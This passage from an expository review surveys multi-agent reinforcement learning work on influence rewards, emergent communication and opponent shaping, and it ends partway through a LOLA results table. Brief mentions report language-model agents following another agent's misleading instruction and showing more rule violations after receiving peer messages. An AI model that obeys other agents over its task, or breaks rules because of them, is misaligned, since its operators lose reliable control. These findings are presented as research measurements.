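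The plain learner's score of 89 in Cleanup is unusually high. In *train_baseline might not working in cleanup environment*, a discussion of the games' open-source code, joonleesky (2019) reported that all the agents were still earning nothing after about 20 million steps. Natasha Jaques replied that A3C agents normally scored zero and that the paper's higher score came from a "super extensive hyperparameter sweep". Compared with a more typical plain learner, all the influence agents would look better in Cleanup, but their order would stay the same.

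### How far the scores are comparable

Jaques and colleagues tuned each version separately, so the agents differed in much more than how they exerted influence. In the best settings, the message agents' initial learning rate was about twice that of the MOA agents in Cleanup and about a third of it in Harvest. The experimenters also raised the weight on the influence reward gradually during training, over a period 40 times as long for the MOA agents as for the message agents in Cleanup and 28 times as long in Harvest. Separate tuning is a reasonable way to give each method its best chance, but it makes a difference in scores hard to attribute to any one feature.

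The agents also received different information, namely the others' symbols in the message version and the others' latest actions in the MOA version. The best settings for the visible-action agents also differed, using measures of influence other than the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

Five seeds may be too few for a game in which success is erratic. When joonleesky reran inequity aversion in Cleanup with five seeds and the same hyperparameters, the score rose sharply in only one. If each run of a method had a one in five chance of scoring 1,000 and otherwise scored zero, the method's true average would be 200, but the average of five runs would be zero about 33 per cent of the time, 200 about 41 per cent, and 400 or more about 26 per cent. Two equally good methods could easily have averages as far apart as 166 and 392.

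The runs that Jaques and colleagues reported may have been less erratic than this. They found significant differences between influence agents and their baselines, and the influence agents kept their advantage when results were averaged over the five best settings for each kind of agent, with five seeds per setting. This is good evidence that the influence reward helps. It is weaker evidence about which version is best, because they did not test the versions against each other.

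In Harvest, they also dropped every run in which one agent failed to learn to collect apples, as Hughes and colleagues had done. Such runs can have a very high collective reward because four agents deplete the apples less than five do, so keeping them would have counted one agent's failure as cooperation. The Harvest averages therefore cover only runs in which every agent learned to collect apples, and the paper does not report how many runs were dropped for each version.

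As another check on unequal outcomes, Jaques and colleagues multiplied collective reward by 1 − G, where G is the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is zero when all agents earn the same. If five agents share 392 points equally, the adjusted score is still 392. If one earns nothing and the other four earn 98 each, G is 0.2 and the score falls to about 314. If one agent earns everything, G is 0.8 and the score is about 78. The influence agents still outperformed the plain and ablated agents on this measure, so their higher totals did not come merely from a few agents doing well while others did badly. However, the adjustment is mild, since leaving one agent with nothing lowers the score by only a fifth.

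### Free-riding on cleaning

The message agents may have scored low in Cleanup because messages change what agents know but not their incentive to free-ride. An agent can learn from a message that the river is filling with waste, but it still loses apples by going to clean the river. The part of each message agent that chose actions learned only from environment reward, and in the best Cleanup setting the part that chose symbols learned only from influence. Cleaning was therefore rewarded only through apples that the agent might later pick.

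Jaques explained in the code discussion that even when one agent learns to clean, the others can eat all the resulting apples before it reaches them, so it eventually unlearns cleaning. People face the same problem. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* found that players who cleaned more than their group's average collected fewer apples than their peers.

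In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how much this incentive matters in their own versions of the games. Their agents learned with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which limits how far each update can change a policy. In one set of experiments, each agent kept part of its reward and shared the rest equally among the others. The first column below shows how much an agent gained when another agent earned a reward, relative to what it gained when it earned the same reward itself.

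| Value of another agent's reward | Clean Up | Harvest: Open |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (self-interested) | 0 | 67 |
| 0.25 | 1260 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 1780 | 283 |
| 0.75 | 1310 | 393 |
| 1 (fully shared) | 970 | 420 |

Self-interested agents earned nothing in Clean Up, but a fairly small stake in each other's rewards was enough to get the river cleaned. Full sharing did worse than partial sharing in this game. Guo and colleagues suggest that agents with a fully shared reward find it hard to tell which of their own actions helped, and can benefit from the others' work without contributing. In the open version of Harvest, a small stake barely helped, and the best result required full sharing.

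These results show that the incentive to free-ride can prevent cooperation in Cleanup and that changing it makes a large difference. It is still a conjecture that this incentive explains why messages did worse than the MOA. The main evidence against it is the visible-action version, which, like the MOA, rewarded the acting policy for influence but scored only 190 in Cleanup, close to the message agents' 166.

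### Reward for influential actions

The MOA version changes the acting policy's incentives because an agent earns extra reward when its actions affect its neighbours. In Cleanup, this could reduce the reward an agent gives up by spending time at the river, where it collects no apples but can still earn the bonus by influencing other agents within view.

The bonus could be large enough to matter. The 392 points in Cleanup amount to about 78 per agent, or 0.078 per step if an episode lasts 1,000 steps. With the best weight of 0.62, an agent would earn the same amount from an average influence of about 0.13 nats per step, which is less than the 0.37 nats in the earlier example with two equally frequent symbols.

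In Harvest, the same bonus may have distracted the MOA agents. They averaged about 118 points each, and the best weight on the bonus was 2.5. At that weight, an average influence of 0.05 nats per step would have matched their environment reward, so an agent could have gained as much by influencing its neighbours as by managing the apples well. The message agents' weight was higher, at 4.8, but their acting policy never received the bonus, so the bonus could not have drawn them away from the apples.

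This explanation fits the MOA agents' success in Cleanup and their weakness in Harvest. It also fits Guo and colleagues' finding that a small change in incentives had a much larger effect in Clean Up than in open Harvest, although sharing rewards is not the same as rewarding influence. The visible-action version may have scored lower in Cleanup because its bonus was smaller, since only one agent was an influencer and the weight was 0.146. But that version also rewarded the other four agents for being influenced, and it scored highest in Harvest while rewarding influential actions.

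The design shows that the MOA bonus changed the agents' incentives. It is a conjecture that the bonus made them clean more, or manage the apples in Harvest less carefully. Jaques and colleagues did not compare the bonus that agents earned at the river with the bonus they earned in the orchard. A high weight was not clearly a mistake in Harvest, since it came from the best setting they found.

### Staying in view

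Unlike agents in the other two versions, MOA agents earn the bonus only for influencing agents they can see. This may encourage them to stay close together, but Jaques and colleagues note that agents in Harvest must spread out to harvest sustainably.

Crowding would be harmful there in two ways. A full patch that nobody visits produces nothing new, because apples grow back only on cells where agents have picked them. If all five agents gather around another patch, they may pick every apple in it.

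The effect of staying together is less clear in Cleanup. Agents might clean more if they gather at the river, but waste would build up if they gather in the orchard. The visibility rule could therefore help explain the MOA agents' low score in Harvest without explaining their high score in Cleanup.

The restriction is part of the design, but its effect on the scores is conjecture. One could test it directly by recording the distances between agents and comparing MOA agents with and without the restriction. Another test would be to apply the restriction to the message agents and see whether they lose their lead in Harvest.

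### Fear and greed

The two games may also differ in why agents defect. Guo and colleagues compared the rewards of cooperators and defectors in groups with different mixes of the two. In Clean Up, they found that the motive for defecting was greed. Apples grew only if at least three agents cleaned, but once enough did, another agent earned more by leaving the work to them. In the open version of Harvest, they found that the motive was fear. An agent did better by cooperating if all the others cooperated, but a single defector could ruin the patches for everyone.

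This makes open Harvest more like a stag hunt, where a reassuring message can help. In Cleanup, a player who is sure that others will clean has more reason to stay in the orchard. This difference would fit the results, in which the message agents did better than the MOA agents in Harvest and worse in Cleanup.

There are several reasons to doubt this explanation. If reassurance was what mattered, the message agents' advantage over plain learners should have been larger in Harvest, but it was about the same in both games. The visible-action agents did even better in Harvest without a channel, although they may have signalled through their movements. The incentives also depend on the rules. *OpenSocialJax* found both fear and greed in its own variants of Harvest, where defection earned a higher reward however many others cooperated. Nobody has shown that the message agents used their symbols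 to reassure each other.

### Retests with another algorithm

Later attempts to use influence rewards in these games have been less successful. In *Social curiosity in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning*, a Utrecht University thesis, Heemskerk (2020) trained several kinds of agents with PPO in Cleanup and Harvest. Some received intrinsic rewards, which are given for something other than success in the game, such as influencing other agents or exploring unfamiliar situations. Heemskerk found no conclusive evidence that these rewards significantly changed the outcome, and PPO did not succeed in Harvest at all.

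Heemskerk did not tune the hyperparameters and limits both conclusions to untuned settings. This limitation matters in Cleanup, where even the original plain learners needed a very extensive hyperparameter search to score above zero. The thesis is therefore weak evidence that influence rewards do not work, but good evidence that they do not work automatically with a new algorithm.

Xiang, Cross and colleagues (2023), in *From Centralized to Self-Supervised*, trained groups of five agents with PPO and searched for the best hyperparameters for each method. Their influence agents followed the original MOA version. They compared these with curious agents, which earned a bonus for failing to predict their next observation.

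In Cleanup, the influence agents did only slightly better than plain PPO learners and about as well as the curious agents, whose bonus had nothing to do with other agents. The influence reward may therefore have helped partly by encouraging exploration, though the similar scores do not prove that the two rewards worked the same way. In Harvest, Xiang and colleagues found no substantial difference between most of the methods.

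The best agents in Cleanup, by a large margin, had a social value orientation, a preference for a particular balance between their own reward and the others'. The preference varied within the group but was generally very altruistic. This group and the curious one divided the work the same way, with three agents concentrating on cleaning and two on eating, but the agents with social preferences were better at their roles. Groups that cleaned more waste also earned more, with a correlation of 0.88.

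Xiang and colleagues trained for at most a million steps to see which methods learn quickly. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* reports that the original influence agents took 300 million steps to reach about 200 points in Cleanup. A method that needs long training would look weak after a million steps, so the retest does not contradict the original final scores. It suggests that the large advantage of the MOA agents in Cleanup depends on long training, the original algorithm or particular settings. The retest did not test messages, since none of the agents had a communication channel.

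### Influence through a channel in another game

Kölle, Tochtermann and colleagues (2025), in *PIMAEX*, returned to influence through messages but added a direction to the reward. The channel and the counterfactual messages work as in the original message version, but the speaker j earns, for each listener k,

α × influence + β × influence × k's reward + γ × effect on k's expected future reward.

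The first term is essentially the original influence reward. The second gives the speaker a share of the listener's reward, in proportion to the speaker's influence on the listener. The third rewards the speaker for increasing the listener's expected future reward. The listener's reward can include a curiosity bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations, so a speaker can gain by sending others to explore.

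For the second term, influence can be the logarithm of the factor by which the message changed the probability of the action the listener took. Suppose a message raises this probability from 0.5 to 0.9, and the listener then receives a reward of 1. The speaker gets β ln(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59β. If the listener's reward is −1 instead, the speaker loses 0.59β. If the message had lowered the probability to 0.1 but the listener still took the action and received 1, the speaker would lose about 1.61β for discouraging it. The original reward would count the message as influential in all three cases, regardless of the outcome.

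Kölle and colleagues found that agents using this method outperformed agents without it in Consume/Explore, a game designed so that easy rewards tempt agents away from exploring. This shows that rewarding influential messages can be useful outside Cleanup and Harvest, and with PPO instead of A3C, but they did not test the method in either of those games. The speakers' reward also depends on their listeners' success, unlike the reward of the message agents in Cleanup, so the result is not evidence that rewarding influence alone would have been enough.

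### Gossip in Harvest

*Gossip Agents* tested communication in Harvest more directly. Ten self-interested agents formed opinions of each other from what they saw. They lowered their opinion of an agent that ate one of the last two apples in view and raised it if the agent stood next to such an apple without eating it. They could then average their opinions with those of nearby agents or the whole group.

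Every group with reputations earned more than 110 points per agent. Without reputations, agents peaked at about 67 early in training, then fell to about 50 as they learned to strip the apple patches. The average step at which they collected apples fell from about 480 to 260 over training. Groups with reputations made the apples last longer and fired the time-out beam at each other less, so their higher scores did not come from removing more competitors from play.

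Most of the improvement in reward did not require gossip. Agents that did not share their opinions also earned more than 110 points. Wider sharing raised rewards somewhat, made the apples last longer, and gave more consistent results across the ten runs. But sharing opinions with everyone made rewards less equal, possibly because the whole group targeted agents with bad reputations.

The improvement probably came mainly from making reputation part of the reward. At each step, an agent received its average reputation, a number between −1 and 1, in addition to any reward for apples. An agent with a perfect reputation therefore earned the equivalent of an apple at every step, whether or not it ate one. This changed the incentive to strip the patches, whereas cheap talk does not change payoffs. The agents also could not lie, because the program shared their opinions truthfully. The experiment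 supports the idea that information about past behaviour can help sustain a commons, but it does not show that self-interested agents would learn to provide that information honestly.

### Higher scores without messages

The highest scores in these games since the original experiments have come mainly from changing what agents are rewarded for. Guo and colleagues recorded 1,780 points in Clean Up, far above the MOA agents' 392, but the scores are not directly comparable because their games had different maps and gave agents a smaller view. Their comparison also did not include agents with a message channel or an influence reward.

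*Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020) let agents reward each other. In a small version of Cleanup, one agent learned to pick apples and reward another for cleaning. These agents outperformed inequity-averse ones. The paper argues indirectly that they would also outperform influence agents, because on the original map inequity aversion had reached about 250 points after 160 million steps, compared with 200 for social influence after 300 million. But the social influence score comes from the visible-action experiment. The MOA agents reached a final score of 392, so the argument does not apply to the strongest influence agents in Cleanup.

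Another promising kind of model estimates how well other agents are doing, rather than predicting their actions as the MOA in the influence experiments does. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) trained agents to care about how others were doing without seeing their rewards. Each agent learned to predict its own reward, then applied this model to what it saw happen to the others to estimate how much it would have earned in their place. The agent's social preferences turn this estimate into a reason to help.

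In Clean Up, the best of these agents matched agents that could see everyone's true rewards. Inequity-averse agents that relied on estimates produced more than those with the true rewards, and their worst-off member earned more than twice as much. In Harvest, agents that saw the true rewards earned the highest collective reward. Mohamed and colleagues attribute this partly to poor estimates, because the beam's large penalty dominated what the reward model learned. They add that nearly all the extra production went to one agent.

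The MOA agents similarly did well in Cleanup and less well in Harvest. Prediction errors might have contributed to that difference too, but this is also conjecture, since Jaques and colleagues did not report how accurate their MOAs were in the two games.

Agents that predict others accurately also need a reason to act on their behalf before they will cooperate. The language models in *OpenSocialJax* could not communicate, but they kept notes on what they had seen the others do. When five copies of Claude Opus 5.5 played Harvest, they made the apples last much longer than other models did by waiting for them to grow back. But from the third trial on, almost all of them decided that holding back was not worthwhile because the others would take the apples anyway. When one copy played with four different models, the group exhausted the apples as quickly as the less patient teams had, and that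 copy noted that apples held back "mostly go to others."

The same mixed group did much better in Cleanup, where one agent could keep the river clean enough for everyone, than in Harvest, where four agents could strip the orchard even if the fifth held back. The Claude agent kept cleaning even after identifying another player that never cleaned. The group collected more apples than any team of identical models except the all-Claude team. But Claude earned far less than it had among its own copies, and the players that cleaned least gained the most.

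## Testing whether the messages change anything

In the games Cleanup and Harvest, agents with a message channel earned more reward when training also rewarded them for influential messages. This doesn't show whether the gain came from agents reading each other's messages. More direct tests examine what a speaker's messages are related to, and whether the listener would have acted differently after a different message.

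### Why a higher score is weak evidence

*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) reviews how researchers detect learned communication. All the papers it surveys relied on reward or task success. These measures are adequate in games where agents can only send and receive signals, such as one where a listener has to pick out the object a speaker describes. In games where agents also act, one training method may score higher than another because its agents have learned to act better.

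Lowe and colleagues accept that if agents earn more reward with a channel than without one, they must be using it somehow. But in their main test of messages, Jaques and colleagues compared two groups that both had a channel, only one of which received the influence reward. The parts of the network that choose symbols and actions share layers, so this reward could have improved the agents' actions without making their symbols more useful.

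Switching off the channel after training is also an unreliable test, because blank messages may be unlike anything the listener's network saw in training and can disrupt its behaviour even if the real messages carried no information. Lowe and colleagues recommend training agents from scratch with and without a channel. *Decentralized Master-Mind* (2026), a study of agents that must find routes without colliding, used a less disruptive test on trained agents, shuffling the messages among them. This kept the messages realistic but broke their link to the sender. The paper cautions that such tests measure what trained agents rely on, not how well agents would do if trained without messages.

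### Measures of signalling and listening

Lowe and colleagues admit that positive signalling (messages related to what the sender sees or does) and positive listening (messages that change what the receiver does) are so loosely defined that most agents with a communication channel show both to some degree. It is therefore more useful to measure how much an agent signals or listens than whether it does so at all.

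Speaker consistency, a standard measure of signalling, is the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action. If an agent cleans and picks apples equally often, and always sends one symbol before cleaning and another before picking, its consistency is 0.69 nats, even if every listener ignores the messages.

Instantaneous coordination is the mutual information between the speaker's message and the listener's next action. It can miss cases where the listener's response to a message depends on the situation. Lowe and colleagues give the example of a game whose payoffs change every round, in which the speaker always announces its action truthfully and the listener always chooses the best reply. The best reply to "action 1" is sometimes action 1 and sometimes action 2. Over many rounds, the listener takes each action equally often after each message, so the measure is zero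 even though the listener uses every announcement.

The causal influence of communication avoids this problem because the experimenter changes the message while keeping the listener's situation the same. This is essentially the calculation behind the influence reward, used as a test instead of a training signal. Lowe and colleagues developed this calculation at the same time as Jaques and colleagues.

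A listener may also react to some symbols and not others. In *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods*, Cope and Schoots (2021) count how many alternative messages would have changed the listener's action. Suppose a listener treats one of nine symbols as an alarm and the other eight alike. The count is eight when it hears the alarm, because any other symbol would have changed its action, and one when it hears an ordinary symbol, because only the alarm would have.

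Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Language*, reviewed 181 publications and found that measures of how agents use messages were fairly well established but less common than measures of what the messages mean. The choice of measure matters in *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which measures listening by the gain in reward and consistency by the similarity of an agent's messages about the same type of event. An agent that always sent the same message would score perfectly on consistency. The paper's more convincing evidence is a case where one agent finds the prey and broadcasts a message, and a second agent, which cannot see, immediately turns towards the prey.

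### Signals without listeners

Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of agents on simple games in which each agent chose from two, four or eight actions and a table gave both agents' payoffs. Both agents could see the full table. Before acting, one agent sent a symbol and the other replied with one. Sending a symbol did not directly change the payoffs, and the agents had no memory of earlier rounds.

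When the payoffs stayed the same throughout training, the agents did not learn to communicate. In the prisoner's dilemma, they settled on mutual defection and earned 1 each. In the game where one player prefers the opera and the other a fight, they averaged 1.5 each, the highest average possible for a pair, so they were always choosing the same event. They could do this without communicating because each had adapted to the other's habitual choice during training. Speaker consistency was zero in both games. It is always zero for an agent that never varies its action, whatever symbols it sends, but such an agent isn't using the symbols it receives either.

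Lowe and colleagues then drew new payoffs at random every round, which made the partner's action harder to predict. The agents now seemed to communicate. With two actions each, speaker consistency was 0.187, compared with 0.001 for random messages, and one agent in a typical pair clearly signalled its next action.

Replacing the messages showed that listeners mostly ignored them. In 89.3 per cent of games with two actions each, causal influence was within 2 per cent of its minimum, the value it takes when changing the message has no effect. The share was 97.9 per cent with four actions and 99.9 per cent with eight. In these figures the minimum is the logarithm of the number of symbols, not zero, so the message's effect is the amount above the minimum. That amount averaged 0.022 with two actions, 0.005 with four and less than 0.001 with eight.

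Some of this was unavoidable in the smallest games. In about half of two-action games with random payoffs, an agent's best action is the same whatever its partner does, so a message about the partner's plans should not change its choice. With eight actions, this happens in only about one game in two million. Messages could therefore have mattered in nearly all of the largest games, yet they had the least effect there.

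### Where the signals came from

In another test, Lowe and colleagues scrambled the messages throughout training, so that each agent received a random symbol unrelated to the one its partner had sent. Nothing an agent sent could affect its partner, yet speaker consistency was about the same as before:

| Training | Consistency, 2 actions | Consistency, 4 actions | Consistency, 8 actions | Reward, 2 actions |
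|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 | 1.43 |
| Scrambled messages | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 | 1.42 |
| No training of the message output | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 | 1.39 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 | 1.41 |

The consistency came from the layers that the message and action outputs shared. The agent can choose well only if those layers represent situations differently when they call for different actions. Suppose one number in the last shared layer is positive when the agent is about to take action 1 and negative when it is about to take action 2. A message output with random weights also receives this number, so it will tend to send different symbols in the two cases. The symbols then predict the action even though the agent never learned to signal.

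Shared layers explain why consistency survived when Lowe and colleagues left the message output untrained, and why it nearly vanished when they gave messages a separate network. With two actions, consistency was 0.169 normally, 0.195 with scrambled messages and 0.016 with separate networks. With four actions, separate networks reduced it by only about three quarters, so shared layers may not account for all of it there. Results were similar when agents remembered the previous five rounds.

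Even an accidental signal could be useful to a listener, so Lowe and colleagues also investigated why the agents ignored it. They trained additional networks to predict an agent's action from what its partner could see, with and without the message. The predictions were almost as accurate without the message, because the payoffs already revealed about as much. The speaker saw the same payoffs as the listener, so it had no private information to report, and the listener could learn the speaker's habits during training.

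This shows that these messages were redundant, but talk could still help in the random games that have more than one equilibrium, where an announcement could settle which one to play. Lowe and colleagues conjecture that accidental signalling can happen whenever messages and actions share layers, which is a common design, though they do not claim that such signalling is common.

### The speakers trained for influence

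The message agents in Cleanup and Harvest share layers between messages and actions. Jaques and colleagues found that speakers with the influence reward were more consistent than speakers without it, and took this as a sign that their messages were more meaningful. Given Lowe and colleagues' results, consistency alone is weak evidence of this. Sharing layers cannot fully explain the difference, because the agents without the influence reward shared them too. But if the influence reward led agents to act more decisively, their shared layers might separate their actions more clearly, which would raise consistency as a side effect.

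The measure that Jaques and colleagues used adds to the doubt. It averages two scores, one for how well each symbol predicts the action and one for how well each action predicts the symbol. An agent that always took the same action would get a perfect first score, even if it chose its symbols at random. The mutual information that Lowe and colleagues used would be zero for this agent.

The evidence about listeners is stronger. Jaques and colleagues measured instantaneous coordination for every pair of agents and reported the highest value. It was close to zero without the influence reward. With the reward, it was high only at steps where influence was at least average. Selecting these steps explains part of the result, since influence is high only when a symbol changes the listener's action probabilities. But the selection does not guarantee that a symbol goes with the same action each time,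 so the high coordination suggests that the agents had a fairly stable code.

The influence calculation also directly tests whether agents listen, but training rewarded the speakers for scoring well on this test. Lowe and colleagues warn that agents may exploit any single measure and recommend using several. High influence shows that listeners responded to the symbols, but determining whether the symbols were useful requires separate evidence.

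Influence was above average in fewer than 10 per cent of steps, which Jaques and colleagues attribute to selective listening. A rarely used symbol could produce a similar pattern. In the earlier example, the speaker sent one symbol a tenth of the time and influence was above average only in those steps, although the listener's response to each symbol never changed. Selective listening is still the more likely explanation, because the influence reward pushes speakers towards using their symbols equally often. Data on how often each symbol occurred would help to decide between the two.

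Finally, the correlation between being influenced and earning more is 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest, so influence statistically accounts for about 45 per cent of the variation in reward in Cleanup and 12 per cent in Harvest. These correlations cannot show that the messages caused the higher rewards. Some runs may have gone better overall, or the causation could run the other way, since an agent that is already good at picking apples gains more from learning where they are.

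The correlations are also with each agent's own reward, and in Harvest a message that helps the listener can harm the group. A better test would scramble the symbols that agents in trained groups send and record how each agent's reward and the collective reward changed. Jaques and colleagues did not report this test. Their results are good evidence that listeners responded to messages and moderate evidence that the listeners benefited, but they do not show how much of the groups' higher collective reward came from the messages.

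### When a response is worth having

A message can change behaviour for the worse. In a case from *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* (2026), a language model working alone correctly chose a weather search tool to find the current temperature. When another model told it to read its stored messages instead, it did so and got the step wrong. This message would count as a success if judged by its causal influence.

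*MUTE* (Zuo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measures a message's value as the group's expected return with the message minus its expected return without it. In cooperative games, the method removes low-value messages while the agents continue training. In a game where agents had to reach a goal at the same moment, they still won every time with 99 per cent of their communication removed. In a StarCraft battle, agents won about 80 per cent of the time when the method removed low-value messages, but only about 50 per cent when the same share was removed at random. This suggests that a small share of the messages accounted for much of the benefit of communication. Because training continued, though, the agents may have learned to manage without messages they had previously used.

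This measure can undervalue messages that duplicate each other. If two agents both report the same danger, removing either report does no harm, but removing both could be disastrous. Causal influence has the same problem because it is also measured by changing one message at a time.

Tests also need to separate the effect of a message's content from the effect of receiving any message at all. *SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026) gave language-model agents either a real message from another agent, no message, or a neutral placebo in the same format. In tasks that the receiving agent could complete safely without help, real messages raised the rate of rule violations by 20.3 percentage points compared with no message, but by 16.4 points compared with the placebo. A test that compared real messages only with no message would therefore have overstated the effect of their content by about 4 points.

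### What a message adds to a prediction

The payoffs in Lowe and colleagues' games let the listener predict its partner about as well without the message as with it. The same reasoning applies to agents with a model of other agents (MOA). Let o be everything the listener already observes and a the speaker's next action. The most a message m can tell the listener about that action is

H(a | o) − H(a | o, m),

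where H is the remaining uncertainty. This difference can never exceed H(a | o), the uncertainty before the message arrives. If the speaker has two possible actions and the listener can only guess, a message can remove up to 0.69 nats of uncertainty. If the listener already predicts the action with 95 per cent confidence, at most 0.20 nats remain, and a perfect prediction leaves nothing for the message to add. An agent that predicts its neighbours well may therefore ignore their announcements even when they are honest and everyone's interests agree.

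Messages can become redundant without a separate MOA, as they did when Lowe and colleagues' agents went through ordinary training. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) includes a useful check for language models, which replaces the sender's message with one the receiver generated itself. If the receiver does just as well, it did not need another agent to supply the content.

Messages are much more useful when the sender knows something that the receiver cannot work out. In a game from *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026), only the sender knew the target. The receiver was right 99.9 per cent of the time with the true message, 50.3 per cent with shuffled messages and 50 per cent with none.

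Yoshida and Taniguchi (2025), in *Reward-Independent Messaging for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found that one agent's private knowledge does not help another if the first has no reason to share it. Only one of their two agents could see whether "left" or "right" was correct. Each agent earned 1 for its own correct choice and lost 0.1 for a wrong one, so the informed agent gained nothing by helping. Agents that learned their messages from reward did no better than agents without a channel. When messages were instead trained to help reconstruct what all the agents had seen, the pair earned close to the maximum of 2. Replacing these messages with random or blank ones sharply reduced performance, which confirms that the trained agents relied on them.

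In Cleanup and Harvest, a listener may be able to see a speaker at some points in an episode and not at others. A message from a visible neighbour may add little, while one from an agent out of sight at the river could be much more useful. If this explains when messages matter, speakers should have more influence over listeners that cannot see them. Researchers could test this by using Jaques and colleagues' measure to compare the influence of visible and hidden speakers.

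## Experiments with agents that model how others learn

An agent that predicts its neighbours well gains little from their announcements, but accurate predictions do not give it a reason to cooperate. In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026), agents that learned their partner was cooperative became only slightly more cooperative, and those with little concern for the partner still mostly defected. Other researchers have therefore built agents that predict more than another agent's next action.

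### Three depths of modelling

The models differ in what they predict about another agent:

- The model of other agents (MOA) in the Cleanup and Harvest experiments predicts what another agent will do next.
- A model of returns estimates how much an action adds to another agent's future reward, or takes from it.
- A model of learning anticipates how an action will change the behaviour that another agent learns.

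Suppose an agent in Cleanup stops cleaning because nobody else has cleaned. An MOA might predict that the agent's neighbours will stay in the orchard at the next step. A model of returns would estimate how many apples they will lose, and a model of learning would predict that this loss will lead them to clean more in later episodes. None of these models needs a message channel, and *Searching with Opponent-Awareness* (2021) uses this difference to distinguish opponent modelling from communication.

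### Learned reciprocity

Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, used a model of returns to train agents that treat others as others treat them. Each group had one selfish agent, the "innovator", and one or more "imitators". An imitator learned to estimate how nice each of the innovator's actions was:

niceness of action a in situation s = Q(s, a) − V(s).

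Here Q is the future reward the imitator expects once the innovator has taken the action, and V is the future reward it expected beforehand. The imitator adds up the niceness of the innovator's actions, giving less weight to older ones, and does the same for its own actions. Besides its ordinary reward, it receives a penalty equal to the squared difference between the two totals.

In the two-player game Coins, an agent gains 1 for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. The imitator's network assigned an average niceness of −0.35 to taking a coin of the other agent's colour and about zero to taking one of the agent's own colour. If the innovator takes one of the imitator's coins and the imitator does nothing, the imitator's penalty is 0.35², or about 0.12 before scaling. Taking one of the innovator's coins in return removes the penalty. Because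 the imitator is penalised for being nicer than the innovator as well as for being nastier, it learns to retaliate, and the innovator learns that stealing is followed by losses.

Eccles and colleagues then placed one innovator with four imitators in Cleanup and Harvest. In Cleanup, these groups cleaned much more waste and earned much more than groups of selfish agents. The innovator periodically went to the river, and several imitators joined it. In Harvest, selfish agents stripped the patches so quickly that their average collection time was about a tenth of the way through the episode, compared with halfway for an even harvest. Groups with imitators also came to strip the patches too quickly early in training, but then recovered.

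Two controls in Cleanup support the explanation. Imitators that copied the innovator's policy without matching its niceness did no better than selfish agents. And when the researchers took an innovator that had learned to clean and trained several copies of it together, without imitators, cleaning and rewards soon fell. The innovator had cooperated because the imitators made cooperation worthwhile. But the imitators reciprocated because the researchers rewarded them for it, so the result doesn't show that self-interested agents would learn to reciprocate. The method also requires all the agents to have the same actions, views and payoffs, since an imitator judges its own actions with a network trained on another agent's.

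In *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026) leave the rewards unchanged. Their agent predicts how its partner will respond to an action, then estimates the partner's payoff by imagining itself in the partner's place. It learns one policy that adds this estimate to its own expected reward and another that subtracts it, and it switches between them according to how cooperative the partner seems. In repeated two-player games, including a small version of Cleanup, a single agent of this kind led ordinary learners to cooperate when they would otherwise have defected. Morri and colleagues restrict the method to two players because a punishment then always reaches the defector.

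### The extra term in LOLA

Both methods build reciprocity in, whereas opponent shaping can produce it from self-interest alone. In opponent shaping, an agent takes into account how its behaviour changes what others learn. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced the approach with a method called LOLA.

An ordinary or "naive" learner adjusts its policy in whatever direction raises its own return, as if the other agent's policy were fixed. A LOLA agent instead tries to raise the return it will get after the other agent's next learning step. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of the two agents' policies, and V₁ and V₂ their expected returns. A naive agent 1 changes θ₁ in the direction ∇₁V₁, where ∇₁ means the rate of change with respect to θ₁. A LOLA agent uses

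∇₁V₁ + η (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂,

where η is the size of the other agent's learning step. In the extra term, ∇₂V₁ is how much agent 1 gains when agent 2's policy changes, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ is how agent 1's policy alters the direction in which agent 2 learns. Multiplying them favours policies that teach agent 2 to do what benefits agent 1.

A simplified prisoner's dilemma shows why this leads to reciprocity. In Foerster and colleagues' version, two cooperators get −1 each, two defectors get −2 each, a lone defector gets 0 and a lone cooperator gets −3. This is the same as giving both players −2 and letting each pay 1 to give the other 2. Suppose agent 2 cooperates with probability y in every round. Agent 1 cooperates with probability x + k if agent 2 cooperated in the previous round, and x if it did not, so k measures how strongly agent 1 reciprocates. Leaving aside the first round and discounting, their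 average rewards per round are

V₁ = −2 − (x + ky) + 2y,

V₂ = −2 − y + 2(x + ky).

Raising x or k makes agent 1 cooperate more often, which lowers its reward if y stays the same. A naive agent 1 therefore reduces x and k to zero. Agent 2's reward then falls by 1 for each unit increase in y, so agent 2 learns to defect as well.

A LOLA agent's update for k includes the extra term. Agent 1 gains 2 − k for each unit increase in y. Agent 2's incentive to raise y is 2k − 1, which grows by 2 for each unit increase in k. The extra term is therefore 2η(2 − k), and the full update for k is −y + 2η(2 − k). With y and η both at 0.5 and k at 0, the full update is 1.5, whereas the naive update is −0.5. Agent 1 therefore starts to reciprocate, and once k passes one half, agent 2 earns more by cooperating.

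The extra term for x is zero because unconditional cooperation does not affect agent 2's incentive, 2k − 1. So LOLA encourages an agent to reward cooperation, but not to cooperate unconditionally.

### What LOLA achieved

In the full experiment, both agents could respond to the outcome of the previous round. Foerster and colleagues trained 50 pairs of each kind, first with exact calculations of the gradients and then with estimates from play. They also recorded how often the agents played tit-for-tat, which means cooperating at first and then copying the partner's last move:

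| Both agents | Probability of tit-for-tat | Average reward per round |
|---|---|---|
| Naive, exact | 20.8% | −1.98 |
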